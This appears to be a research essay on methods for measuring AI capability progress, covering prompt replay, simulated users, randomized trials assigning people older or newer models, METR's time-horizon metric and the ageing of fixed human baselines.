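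Prompts optimised for one model sometimes work well on another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 combinations in which one model solved chess puzzles with a prompt optimised for another. The borrowed prompt helped in 31 cases, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a test of whether one statement follows from another. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a prompt tuned for Claude 3 Haiku worked well on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and attempts to adapt it produced nothing clearly better. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), by contrast, developers of a business search application added new prompts to keep it stable as the underlying models changed. For image models, *ConceptMix++* (2025) found that prompts optimised for DALL-E 3 worked almost as well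 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 as prompts optimised for Stable Diffusion 3.5 itself.

When prompts work better on the model they were written for, replaying old prompts on the new model understates the model effect, while replaying new prompts on the old model overstates it. This is another reason to run both replays, since together they give a low and a high estimate.

Ordinary users' prompts have changed as well, though not always by getting longer. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a 14.9-percentage-point shift from stating the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. A terse prompt from 2025 might well fail on a model from 2023, which would make the strategy effect on the old model negative. But the users may have been saving effort because the newer model allowed it, rather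 than getting worse at prompting. A replay that scores only the output misses that saved effort.

### Conversations and agents

Replay works best when a person writes one prompt and gets one result. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. If the old model wrote a program with two loops and the user replied that the second loop was wrong, that message doesn't apply if the new model wrote the program without loops. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn tests, calls an evaluation static if the transcript is fixed in advance and interactive if the model's replies affect what comes next. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays finished conversations, so its estimates exclude any effect of users adapting later.

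*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an old transcript can distort a result. In this benchmark, an AI-simulated user adds or changes requirements over several turns, and the tested model's final answer passes or fails. The researchers picked pairs of models with opposite results on the same scenario, then gave one model the user messages from the other's conversation. Models that had failed now passed in 45.8% of cases, and models that had passed now failed in 54.2%. When a model received user messages from its own earlier run, only 3.6% of results changed.

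A replayed conversation therefore carries over some of the first model's success or failure, which makes the two models look more alike than they are. Chen and colleagues chose only pairs that disagreed, so the average distortion across all conversations would be smaller. But a measurement of progress depends on the cases where the old and new models differ.

One way to limit the problem is to keep the start of an old conversation and regenerate only the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI to predict how often new models would misbehave. They also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations, which let them separate two sources of error: people had written the older openings to an older model, and the test setup differed from the real product. For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came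 mostly from the setup. In the worst case, the forecast rate of one misbehaviour was 21 times too low. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Replaying older conversations, however, gives less accurate forecasts. Across three models, forecasts of misbehaviour rates based on recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for those based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These errors don't show how far replay would misjudge capability. Regenerating one reply also reveals little about whether a model can complete a long task.

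Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other software. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a form of replay that gives a new model the tool results the old model got. This only works while the new model makes the same requests as the old one, and a better model may well make different ones.

Williams and colleagues instead had a language model invent plausible tool results, with help from the original record, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network access. They then had a judge model try to tell the real continuation of a task from the simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. However, both the simulator and the judge used GPT-5.4, so the judge may miss the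 same flaws the simulator does.

### Simulated users

Another option is to have a language model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. This keeps the user's way of responding constant, rather than their exact words. The simulator can measure a trend without matching people perfectly. If it raises every model's success rate by ten points, the differences between models stay the same. But if its error varies between models, the measured trend will be wrong.

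*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, always with the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and stay polite when things went wrong. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote but only 1% of what GPT-4o wrote.

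An agent that is good at drawing out missing information gains little from that skill when a simulated user volunteers everything. If newer agents are better at it, tests with simulated users will understate progress. Using a more capable model as the simulator won't reliably fix this, because Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not consistently more realistic as users. When they rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

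The choice of simulator also affects the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that agents' success rates on similar retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Upgrading the simulator partway through a benchmark could therefore raise or lower scores even if the agents stayed the same. Compared with people from four countries, simulators understated success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. If that error depends on how hard a task is for the agent, it will exaggerate progress as agents improve and hard tasks become moderately difficult for them.

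Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested whether simulators react to a model's behaviour as people do. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the AI had challenged something they said, compared with 8.2% after it had agreed with them. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly reacted to whether the AI was right, and sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to defend. A simulator with this fault would give misleading results about a change from a model that flatters users to one that disagrees with them. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to the real difference, so each simulator needs to be checked separately.

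Models trained specifically to imitate users can sound much more human. In *TRACER* (2026), judges shown one real and one simulated conversation picked the real one over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model had played the user, but only 49.5% of the time with the trained simulator. However, a simulator that sounds like a user may not behave like one. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), giving simulators examples of a user's earlier messages made the wording of 11 out of 12 models more like the user's, but improved each measure of behaviour for only three of the ten models with complete results. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), which used 351 real sessions, found that a simulator can do well on a single kind of measure while pursuing the wrong goal or ignoring one of the user's constraints.

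Trained simulators can be much cheaper to use in a long benchmark series. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that 100 usable conversations cost $0.11 with its small trained model and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A small model that researchers store themselves is also easier to keep unchanged for years.

Whichever simulator researchers use, they should freeze it for the whole series and regularly compare it with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, then checking whether the ranking of agents stays the same. For measuring a trend, people would need to do these tasks with both the old and new models, because checking only one model cannot reveal whether the simulator's error differs between them.

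A frozen simulator also keeps imitating how people used AI when it was built. Researchers could train a second simulator on recent conversations and run each one with both the old and new models to fill the same two-by-two table. That would capture changes in how people write and respond, but not in how they divide a project among several agents or check the finished work. Measuring those changes requires people to work with each model live.

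## Giving people different models for the same task

In a live comparison of two models, researchers give everyone the same task and the same working time, and randomly assign each person the older or the newer model. Because everyone has AI and nobody chooses their own task, this design avoids the refusals and withheld tasks of METR's late-2025 trial. Unlike in a replay, participants can also change how they check results or divide the work among agents.

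Random assignment makes the two groups equally good at using AI on average, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the model. As in the DALL-E experiments, this difference includes the effects of whatever people do differently because of the model, such as giving it larger pieces of work once they see it can do them.

The result is a difference between two models, not the total effect of AI. In terms of working time,

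(time without AI ÷ time with new model) = (time without AI ÷ time with old model) × (time with old model ÷ time with new model).

A trial of this kind measures only the last ratio. That ratio is useful for tracking the capability trend, but it doesn't show how much faster people work with the new model than without AI. Suppose it is 1.8. If the old model made people twice as fast as they were without AI, the new one makes them 3.6 times as fast. If the old model made the work take 19% longer, as AI did in METR's early-2025 trial, the new one makes people only about 1.5 times as fast.

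### METR's pilot

In February 2026, METR listed fixed-task experiments among the possible replacements for its developer trial, but it had in mind a set task that people would do either with or without AI. For the pilot published on 30 November, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud of METR gave everyone AI. They randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and the script is the program that does it.)

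People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speedup of about 1.8 (8 / 4.4). The speedup is in the human work, not in how fast the finished script ran.

The task suits the design because researchers can measure a script's running time repeatedly and without a judge. Counting active time also avoids a difficulty in METR's earlier trial, where developers started an agent and then worked on something else. But a limit on active time doesn't count the time the AI spends working on its own. If a newer model can run useful experiments for three hours while its user is away, the user's result improves without any extra active time. Limiting active time is appropriate for measuring what an hour of a researcher's attention achieves, but it doesn't show how soon a project will be finished.

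The pilot is better evidence that the method is workable than that Fable 5 makes research in general 1.8 times as fast. It covers one task and one pair of models, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its research posts. The task has a clear goal and every attempt gets a score, so it is the kind of work that AI companies can most easily train models to do. The speedup on vaguer research problems is probably smaller. If work like this took up 30% of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, a 1.8-fold speedup would make the researcher only 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 1.15 times as fast overall.

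### Reading a speedup off two progress curves

To find the time to equal performance, researchers plot each group's average result against hours worked and read off when the new-model group's curve reaches the old-model group's final result. If that happens after t hours of an eight-hour session, the speedup is 8 ÷ t. The running times below, in minutes, are invented.

| Active hours worked | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
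|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script's running time, old model | 60 | 48 | 40 | 35 | 32 |
| Script's running time, new model | 60 | 40 | 32 | 28 | 26 |

People with the old model get the script down to 32 minutes after eight hours. People with the new model reach 32 minutes in four hours, a speedup of 2. Comparing the final scripts shows a smaller improvement, since the new model group's script takes 26 minutes, only 19% less than 32.

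The speedup also depends on the reference point researchers use to compare the groups. After two hours, the old-model group has reached 48 minutes. If progress is steady between measurements, the new-model group reaches the same level after 1.2 hours, a speedup of only 1.7. A series should therefore fix the reference point in advance.

Small errors affect the speedup most where the curves flatten. If the old-model group had ended at 30 minutes instead of 32, the new-model group would have needed five hours to match it, and the speedup would be 1.6. If the old-model group had ended at 34 minutes, the speedup would be 2.3. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling participants from each group with replacement and recalculating the speedup each time.

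Time spent reading the instructions also moves the ratio closer to 1. If everyone in METR's pilot had needed half an hour to read them, the remaining work would have fallen from 7.5 hours to 3.9, a speedup of 1.9. The effect grows as models improve. Once people with the new model match the old result within the first hour, the ratio depends heavily on how fast they read, and the researchers need a harder task.

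METR (2026) uses a similar graph to compare agents with people, but with spending on the horizontal axis. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human spending the same amount achieve equal improvement. Measuring spending would also be useful when comparing two models. Suppose a person costs $150 an hour, the old model $10 and the new one $100. Eight hours of work with the old model cost $1,280 and 4.4 hours with the new one cost $1,100, so the new model reduces time by a factor of 1.8 but spending by a factor of only 1.2.

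Many tasks have no score that rises steadily as people work. Some practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended measuring performance on subtasks, which would give a rough curve. Researchers can also run each model on the task with no human help. If a model does as well alone as with a person, the person's work strategy no longer matters on that task. Such runs involve no active human time, so researchers have to compare clock time or spending instead.

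### Repeating the comparison in waves

A single trial compares two models at one date. To turn it into a series, researchers can compare model n with model n + 1 in one wave, then n + 1 with n + 2 in the next. Each wave thus reruns the newer model from the wave before. In this invented example, the figures are average scores out of 100 on the same task:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
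| Wave 1 | 40 | 52 | |
| Wave 2, a year later | | 58 | 73 |

Between the waves, the score with the newest model rises 21 points, from 52 to 73. Model B hasn't changed, but people score 6 points more with it in wave 2, so 6 of the 21 points come from changes in human practice. The other 15 are the difference between Models B and C in wave 2. Without the rerun of Model B, the researchers would have credited all 21 points to AI progress.

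This is the same split as in a replay that changes people's strategy first and the model second. The other order would require people from wave 1 to use Model C, which did not exist then. Researchers could replay the saved wave 1 prompts on Model C, but they would face the usual problems with replaying conversations and agents.

Reading the 6 points as a change in how people use AI requires several assumptions:

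- Participants in the two waves are equally good at the underlying work. If wave 2 attracts better engineers, their skill will look like better use of AI, so pay, advertising and entry requirements should stay the same.
- Model B is still available and has not changed, although companies retire old models.
- The scaffold, the spending limit and the scoring are the same in both waves.
- Nobody in wave 2 has seen the task or heard how others solved it.
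- Nothing else has made the task easier. If someone released a faster training library between the waves, people could speed up the script more with any model.

Even when these assumptions hold, measuring the change in practice takes many more people than measuring the difference between models. Suppose each group has 25 people and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Both estimates have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so the 15-point difference between models is clear but the 6-point change in practice is not. To have an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 16 people per group for the difference between models and 98 for the change in practice.

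The two estimates also share an error, because both use Model B's score in wave 2. If luck raises that score from 58 to 61, the change in practice appears to be 9 points and the model difference 12. Researchers can reduce this error by making the group that reruns the old model larger than the others.

A harder problem is that people's habits may suit one model more than another. By wave 2, participants may have spent months with models that need little supervision and forgotten how to catch Model B's mistakes. Their score with B might then fall from 52 to 48. The same arithmetic would give a 4-point decline in human practice and a model difference of 25 points, even though people had become better at using the models they work with. The 25 points would correctly measure what wave 2 users lose by going back to B, but would overstate what C would add for people who still knew how to use B.

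Researchers could check how people's use of AI has changed by still giving Model A to a small group in wave 2. If people improve about equally with A and B, they have probably learned something general, such as how to test code. If they do worse with A but better with B, they have probably adapted their habits to newer models. An hour of practice with the assigned model before timing starts would also help people recover old habits, although it won't replace months of use.

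### Measuring and teaching AI skill

Random assignment balances AI skill only on average, so the groups in a small trial can end up uneven. Suppose 12 of 40 participants are experienced with agents, and researchers split the 40 at random into two groups of 20. There is about a 30% chance that one group gets at least twice as many experienced participants as the other. If the experienced participants score 20 points higher than everyone else, a split of eight and four shifts the difference between the groups' average scores by 4 points. Researchers can avoid this by stratifying, which means sorting participants by skill level and then randomly assigning half of each level to each model.

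Researchers need a measure of how skilled participants are at using AI. In its survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked how long people had been programming, and how long they had used language-model tools and agents for it. It also asked how much they spent on AI tools and how much they would hypothetically accept to give them up. These questions are easy to ask, but time spent using a tool isn't the same as skill, and spending partly reflects enthusiasm or an employer's budget. A short work sample would be a better measure. For example, participants could spend half an hour on a small task, all using the same model, and be scored on whether they catch the model's errors as well as on the final result.

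In a series, balancing the groups within each wave on AI skill makes the comparison of models more precise. Choosing participants with the same AI skill in every wave, however, removes much of the change in practice that the rerun is supposed to measure. Researchers should therefore match the waves on programming ability and experience in the field, but let AI skill rise as it does in the population. An entry requirement can also distort the series, because a trial that requires a year's experience with agents will admit an unusual minority at first and later almost everyone.

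The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed also mentioned adjusting for AI skill in the analysis. Between waves, this adjustment estimates only how much of the change in scores the measured skills could explain. If the score with Model B rises by 6 points, but by only 2 after researchers adjust for the work sample, the skills it measures could account for about 4 points. The other 2 points may come from habits the sample missed or from one of the assumptions failing.

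Introductory training narrows the differences between participants and prevents a few people who have never used an agent from dominating the result. But it changes what the trial measures, because trained volunteers may do better than ordinary users. If the researchers improve the course before each wave, they also change how participants use AI. Keeping the course fixed avoids this, though its advice gradually goes out of date.

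Researchers can measure the effect of training by randomising it as well. Each participant gets either the old or the new model, and either training or no training. The scores below are again invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45 | 55 |
| Training | 53 | 72 |

The new model adds 10 points for untrained users and 19 for trained ones. Training adds 8 points with the old model and 17 with the new one. A trial with only untrained users would have missed almost half of the new model's benefit to trained users. Because training is assigned at random, these differences are stronger evidence than a change between waves. The trained row also partly shows how well people would do with a model once they had learned to use it better, but only for methods that somebody already knows how to teach.

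The drawback is the number of people needed. With the same total number of participants, the margin of error for the extra 9 points that training adds on the new model is twice the margin for the average difference between models. Detecting an extra gain from training therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average difference of the same size.

Published uplift trials offer little direct guidance on what the training should contain. Drawing lessons from the Active Site trial, a randomised trial of AI help in biology, METR (2026) says that how to get novices to learn to draw out what new models can do is still an open question. It also asks how researchers can search hundreds of pages of records for the places where a model gave wrong advice. Those records would show which mistakes the training should teach people to catch.

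The time participants are given can matter as much as their training. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the most complex problems. In that time, a beginner can learn a lot about using a model. A one-hour trial might rank two models differently if one is easier to start with and the other becomes more useful with practice. The 2026 study included several models, but its comparison with internet-only work measures the total uplift from having a model. To also estimate the difference between models, researchers would have to assign them at random, because people who choose their own may differ in skill.

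### Learning between tasks and expectations

Researchers need fewer participants if each person works with both models, because differences between people then largely cancel out, as they did in METR's developer trials. People who repeat a task remember the solution, so the researchers need two tasks and four groups to cover both orders of the tasks and both orders of the models. This balances task difficulty and the general effect of practice across the models.

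Having half the people start with each model doesn't balance what they learn from one model and apply to the other. Suppose people score 50 with the old model and 60 with the new one. Using the old model first adds 2 points to their later score with the new one, but using the new model first adds 6 points to their later score with the old one, because they learned a better way to organise the work. People who start with the old model score 50 and then 62, a gain of 12. People who start with the new model score 60 and then 56, a difference of only 4. The average difference is 8, although the true difference is 10. Using only each person's first task would give the right answer, but would discard half the data.

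When everyone works on the same task, people can also share what they learn. A tip about a setting that halves the script's running time could affect the results more than the difference between the models does. If the tip reaches both groups, it makes the models look more alike. The next wave of participants might also hear it, and then their improvement looks like better use of AI.

Participants' expectations are easier to control when everyone gets a model than when one group gets no AI. Practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study thought it was often infeasible to hide from people whether they were using AI. Hiding which model they have is more realistic if both models run behind the same interface with their names removed. Experienced users may still recognise a model from its speed or style. Researchers can check by asking participants at the end to guess which model they had. If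 40 out of 50 guess correctly, the attempt to hide the models has failed.

Hiding the model's name has a drawback too, because it can make the trial understate what the new model adds in ordinary use. People who know they have the newer model may rightly give it longer assignments, while those who don't know may supervise it as closely as an older one. Telling people brings back the risk that those with the old model lose interest or drop out. The risk grows with the age of the old model, which is a reason to compare neighbouring generations. A progress curve also gives some protection against dropout, because if someone leaves after five hours, the analysis can carry the result they had reached by then forward to the end of the session.

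### What a series would cost

METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the biology benchmark VCT and $2.9 million for another, LAB-Bench. Testing a long series of models would cost far more with trials than with benchmarks, because each trial needs new participants. METR notes that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once participants are there. Adding a model is easy to organise, but if each person uses only one model, a third model either needs more participants or leaves fewer for the other two.

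At $150 an hour, participants' pay alone would cost about $38,000 for an eight-hour trial with 16 people per group. Detecting a 6-point change in human practice would take 98 people per group and cost about $235,000 for every wave. A team with a small budget could therefore track the difference between successive models, but would learn little about how human practice was changing.

Many short tasks cost less than one long one. If engineers do 50 tasks of about an hour each, once with model n and once with model n + 1, their pay comes to $15,000 at the same rate. A different engineer has to do each task the second time. If times for the same task typically vary between engineers by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, a measured speedup of 1.8 would have a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.3, which is narrow enough to detect a large improvement but not a 10% one. Fifty tasks also represent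 an engineer's work better than a single script does, but they leave out long projects, and they go out of date when people stop doing by hand what a new model has automated.

Companies could provide similar comparisons when they release models. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that companies often introduce a product in phases because they can't give it to everyone at once, and that academics could use the delay as an experiment at little cost. For some weeks, similar people would use different models. This only works if the order of access doesn't depend on who the users are, so a company couldn't serve its keenest customers first. Users would also be doing their own work, so those with the newer model might take on harder tasks.

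## Fixed human baselines and how they age

Comparing two models directly doesn't show how far either is ahead of people working without AI. To measure that, researchers can freeze the human baseline. They test a group of people without AI once and compare every later system with that group's results, so they don't have to recruit a new group for each model.

In the notation from the start, b₀ and b₁ are then the same number. They cancel, so the gap between AI and people changes only when the measured result Y changes. A moving baseline instead follows what people can do today with ordinary tools, which now include AI. The two can show opposite trends, as in this invented example of hours spent on one job:

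| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer without AI, measured once in 2022 | 10 | 10 |
| Engineer with the tools most firms use | 8 | 5 |
| Engineer with the newest AI system | 5 | 4 |
| Speedup over the fixed baseline | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Speedup over the moving baseline | 1.6 | 1.25 |

The newest system's advantage grows against the fixed baseline but shrinks against the moving one. The fixed baseline measures how much faster the work has become since 2022, while the moving baseline measures how much a typical firm would gain today by switching to the newest system. Only the fixed baseline is suitable for tracking the capability trend, because the moving one improves whenever older AI spreads. But even the fixed baseline doesn't isolate the model's contribution here, since the fall from 5 hours to 4 may come partly from engineers using AI better.

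### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which avoids that last problem because the AI works alone. The scale still depends on people, because METR rates each task by how long people take to do it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates a human time for each task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and put the typical number of human attempts per task at about four. METR drops the failed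 attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task's human time is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours.

The AI then attempts each task in six independent runs. For each model, METR fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people t minutes, α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is how fast those log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

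t = 2^(α/β).

With α = 4 and β = 0.8, for example, a model's 50% horizon is 2⁵ = 32 minutes. The model has a 69% chance of success on a 16-minute task and a 31% chance on a 64-minute one. Its 80% horizon is about 10 minutes, less than a third of its 50% horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

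The people whose completion times set the scale were also new to the projects. METR describes a two-hour task as one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and thinks its times probably overstate how long someone would need for equivalent work in their own job. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial knew their projects well and would have set a different scale.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get steadily harder for AI as human time increases, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes. An AI therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but unusually fast growth between 2 and 30 minutes may reflect the scale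 more than improvement in the models.

### Which errors in human times change the trend

Suppose a task's true human time is t but the recorded time is c × tᵏ. If k is 1, all recorded times and horizons are wrong by the same factor c, but the time horizons take to double stays the same. If k is greater than 1, the error grows with the length of the task, and the measured doubling time is the true one divided by k.

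For example, a true horizon might grow from 1 hour to 16 hours over 16 months, doubling every 4 months. If the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 16-hour tasks, the measured horizon reaches 32 hours. It therefore appears to double five times instead of four, or once every 3.2 months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in the human task times affects METR's results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look too short, because someone who gives up after six hours would probably have needed longer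 than the people who finished.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners (the people whose task times METR records) had worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times are too short mainly for long tasks, and the time horizons understate the rate of progress.

### Tasks too long to time

METR (2026) noted in a progress report that the tasks behind the original horizon mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. In the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a member of the team that wrote the original paper said METR had spent over $150,000 on human timings. At $150 an hour, four attempts at one 40-hour task would cost $24,000, and some would probably fail.

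Where METR lacks a reliable human time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks had such estimates, which were concentrated among the longest tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times.

These estimates are probably rough. Barry, who has worked on METR's statistical analysis, recalled hearing that for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the measured time. If errors of this size were independent and as often too low as too high, averaging over 26 tasks would typically reduce the error to a factor of about 1.3. But a shared tendency to guess too high would not average out, and because the estimates are for tasks at the long end of the scale, it would make progress look faster than it was.

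At first, the use of estimated human times hardly affected the results. One outside reanalysis removed every task with an estimated time and got the same headline results, probably because most of those tasks were so hard that no AI had completed them. Models have since reached the long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks, their guessed human times and a suite that the best models had nearly saturated. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

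The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Faisal also reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

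For the newest models, the baseline consists largely of experts' estimates of how long people would take to do the tasks. These estimates could drift as working habits change. An expert who has handed this kind of work to agents for two years may misremember how long it took by hand, or may unconsciously assume the use of today's tools. This could affect estimates made for new tasks in 2026, but not times that METR measured in 2024.

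Researchers could detect drift in experts' time estimates by including a few tasks with measured times in each round. If experts estimate 10 hours for a set of 10-hour tasks one year and 13 hours two years later, their other estimates have probably risen by about 30% too. This only works if the experts don't know the measured times, and it is least reliable for tasks much longer than any people have been timed on.

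*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates human completion times from models' results. It infers each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. The method reproduced METR's exponential trend and is much cheaper than timing people. However, it assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, which Nguyen and Fithian found is untrue between 2 and 30 minutes. It also assumes that AI and people find the same tasks hard. If models suddenly learn a kind of task that still takes people a week, the method will record that task as short. The method also collects no new human timings, so its baseline is as old as the timings it started from.

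Longer horizons are also harder to interpret, even with perfect timings. METR (2026) pointed out in January that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. It is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job independently or would need the same feedback a person gets from a manager.

### Hours of an unassisted 2022 engineer

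Time horizons describe AI working alone. One proposal would extend the same scale to people working with AI by expressing their results in hours of work by an unassisted 2022 engineer. In its example, a basic JavaScript interpreter might have taken such an engineer 80 hours. If someone with a current coding agent builds one in 4 hours, the speedup is 20x. If someone with next year's agent needs 2 hours, it is 40x. The unit is easy to understand, and researchers can use it to compare results from different years without finding a new no-AI group for each.

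The proposal's own supporters raise serious objections to it. People are increasingly unwilling to work without AI, so new baseline data are hard to collect. Researchers would need old tasks that people have already been timed on and that are not in the models' training data. METR's tasks are good candidates, but they no longer reflect the work that matters in today's economy, and they are becoming saturated. Once AI can do a task alone, studying a person working with AI on that task reveals little about what the person adds. The supporters expect such studies to remain informative for models of 2026 and 2027, but probably not for later ones.

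A more important limitation for measuring AI progress is that the unit fixes the baseline but not the work strategy. In the JavaScript example, the speedup doubles from 20 to 40 only because the time with AI falls from 4 hours to 2, which could reflect a better model, a more skilled user or both. The 80-hour baseline cancels when the two years are compared, so an error in it would change both speedups but not the ratio between them. To isolate the model's contribution, researchers still have to give similar people the old and new models at the same date. The 2022 figure gives them a starting point for measuring the total speedup.

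A fixed baseline of unassisted human times stays comparable across years only if everyone agrees on what "unassisted" means. An engineer in 2022 had search engines, code libraries and autocomplete, and the same task would have taken much longer without them.

### What changes after the baseline is frozen

A frozen baseline stays useful as long as researchers know which people and tasks it describes. Several changes can make this unclear, especially when researchers add newly timed tasks to old ones and treat all the times as equivalent.

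Baseliners may secretly use AI, as a few developers did in METR's early-2025 trial. People paid to work as fast as possible may be more tempted to do so. If a share q of the successful attempts use AI, and AI multiplies the time those attempts take by r, the geometric mean is multiplied by r^q. If AI halves the time, using it in 6% of attempts (the rate in that trial) shortens the mean by only 4%, but using it in half of them shortens it by 29%. If covert use becomes more common as researchers time longer tasks, those tasks will look too short and AI progress will look too slow.

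The tools people may openly use also differ. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies a similar method to another set of machine-learning tasks, notes that METR let baseliners use language models on the tasks it took from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research work. That probably shortened the human times and so lowered the measured horizons. The WeirdML baseline times are for a typical AI researcher working without AI, but a language model estimated them. An hour therefore means something different in each series, and even within METR's suite it doesn't always mean an hour without AI.

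People's unaided skills can also change. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it, but afterwards did worse without it than a control group. A version of the same model designed as a tutor, with guidance from teachers, largely avoided the harm. The students were still learning the subject, so the experiment doesn't show that experienced professionals lose skills they already have. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) reviews related research and concludes that handing work to AI may weaken particular skills but has not been shown to cause a general decline.

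People can also get better at a task without AI, as the fact-checkers mentioned at the start did with practice. Using their first-wave scores as the baseline would have overstated how well any later AI performed relative to people.

Heydari uses an invented example to show how declining skill can mislead researchers who remeasure the baseline each time. People with AI fall from 90 points to 85, while people without it fall from 80 to 70. AI's apparent contribution grows from 10 points to 15, even though both groups are doing worse. Against a baseline frozen at 80, the lead would shrink from 10 points to 5, and the decline would be obvious. If the AI alone scores 75 throughout, people with AI stay 10 points ahead of the better solo score, whether human or AI (80 at first, then 75). A frozen baseline is safest for detecting a decline in absolute results, but it no longer shows how well today's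 workers would do without the AI.

Finally, people stop doing some tasks by hand. Engineers used to spend a lot of time building basic components for React, a tool for making web pages, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely automated that work. The old human times still show how hard those tasks were, but an employer can't count them as time a new model would save, because its engineers no longer do the work by hand. Anyone who times the tasks again will have to recruit people who are out of practice, and may conclude that the tasks are harder than they are.

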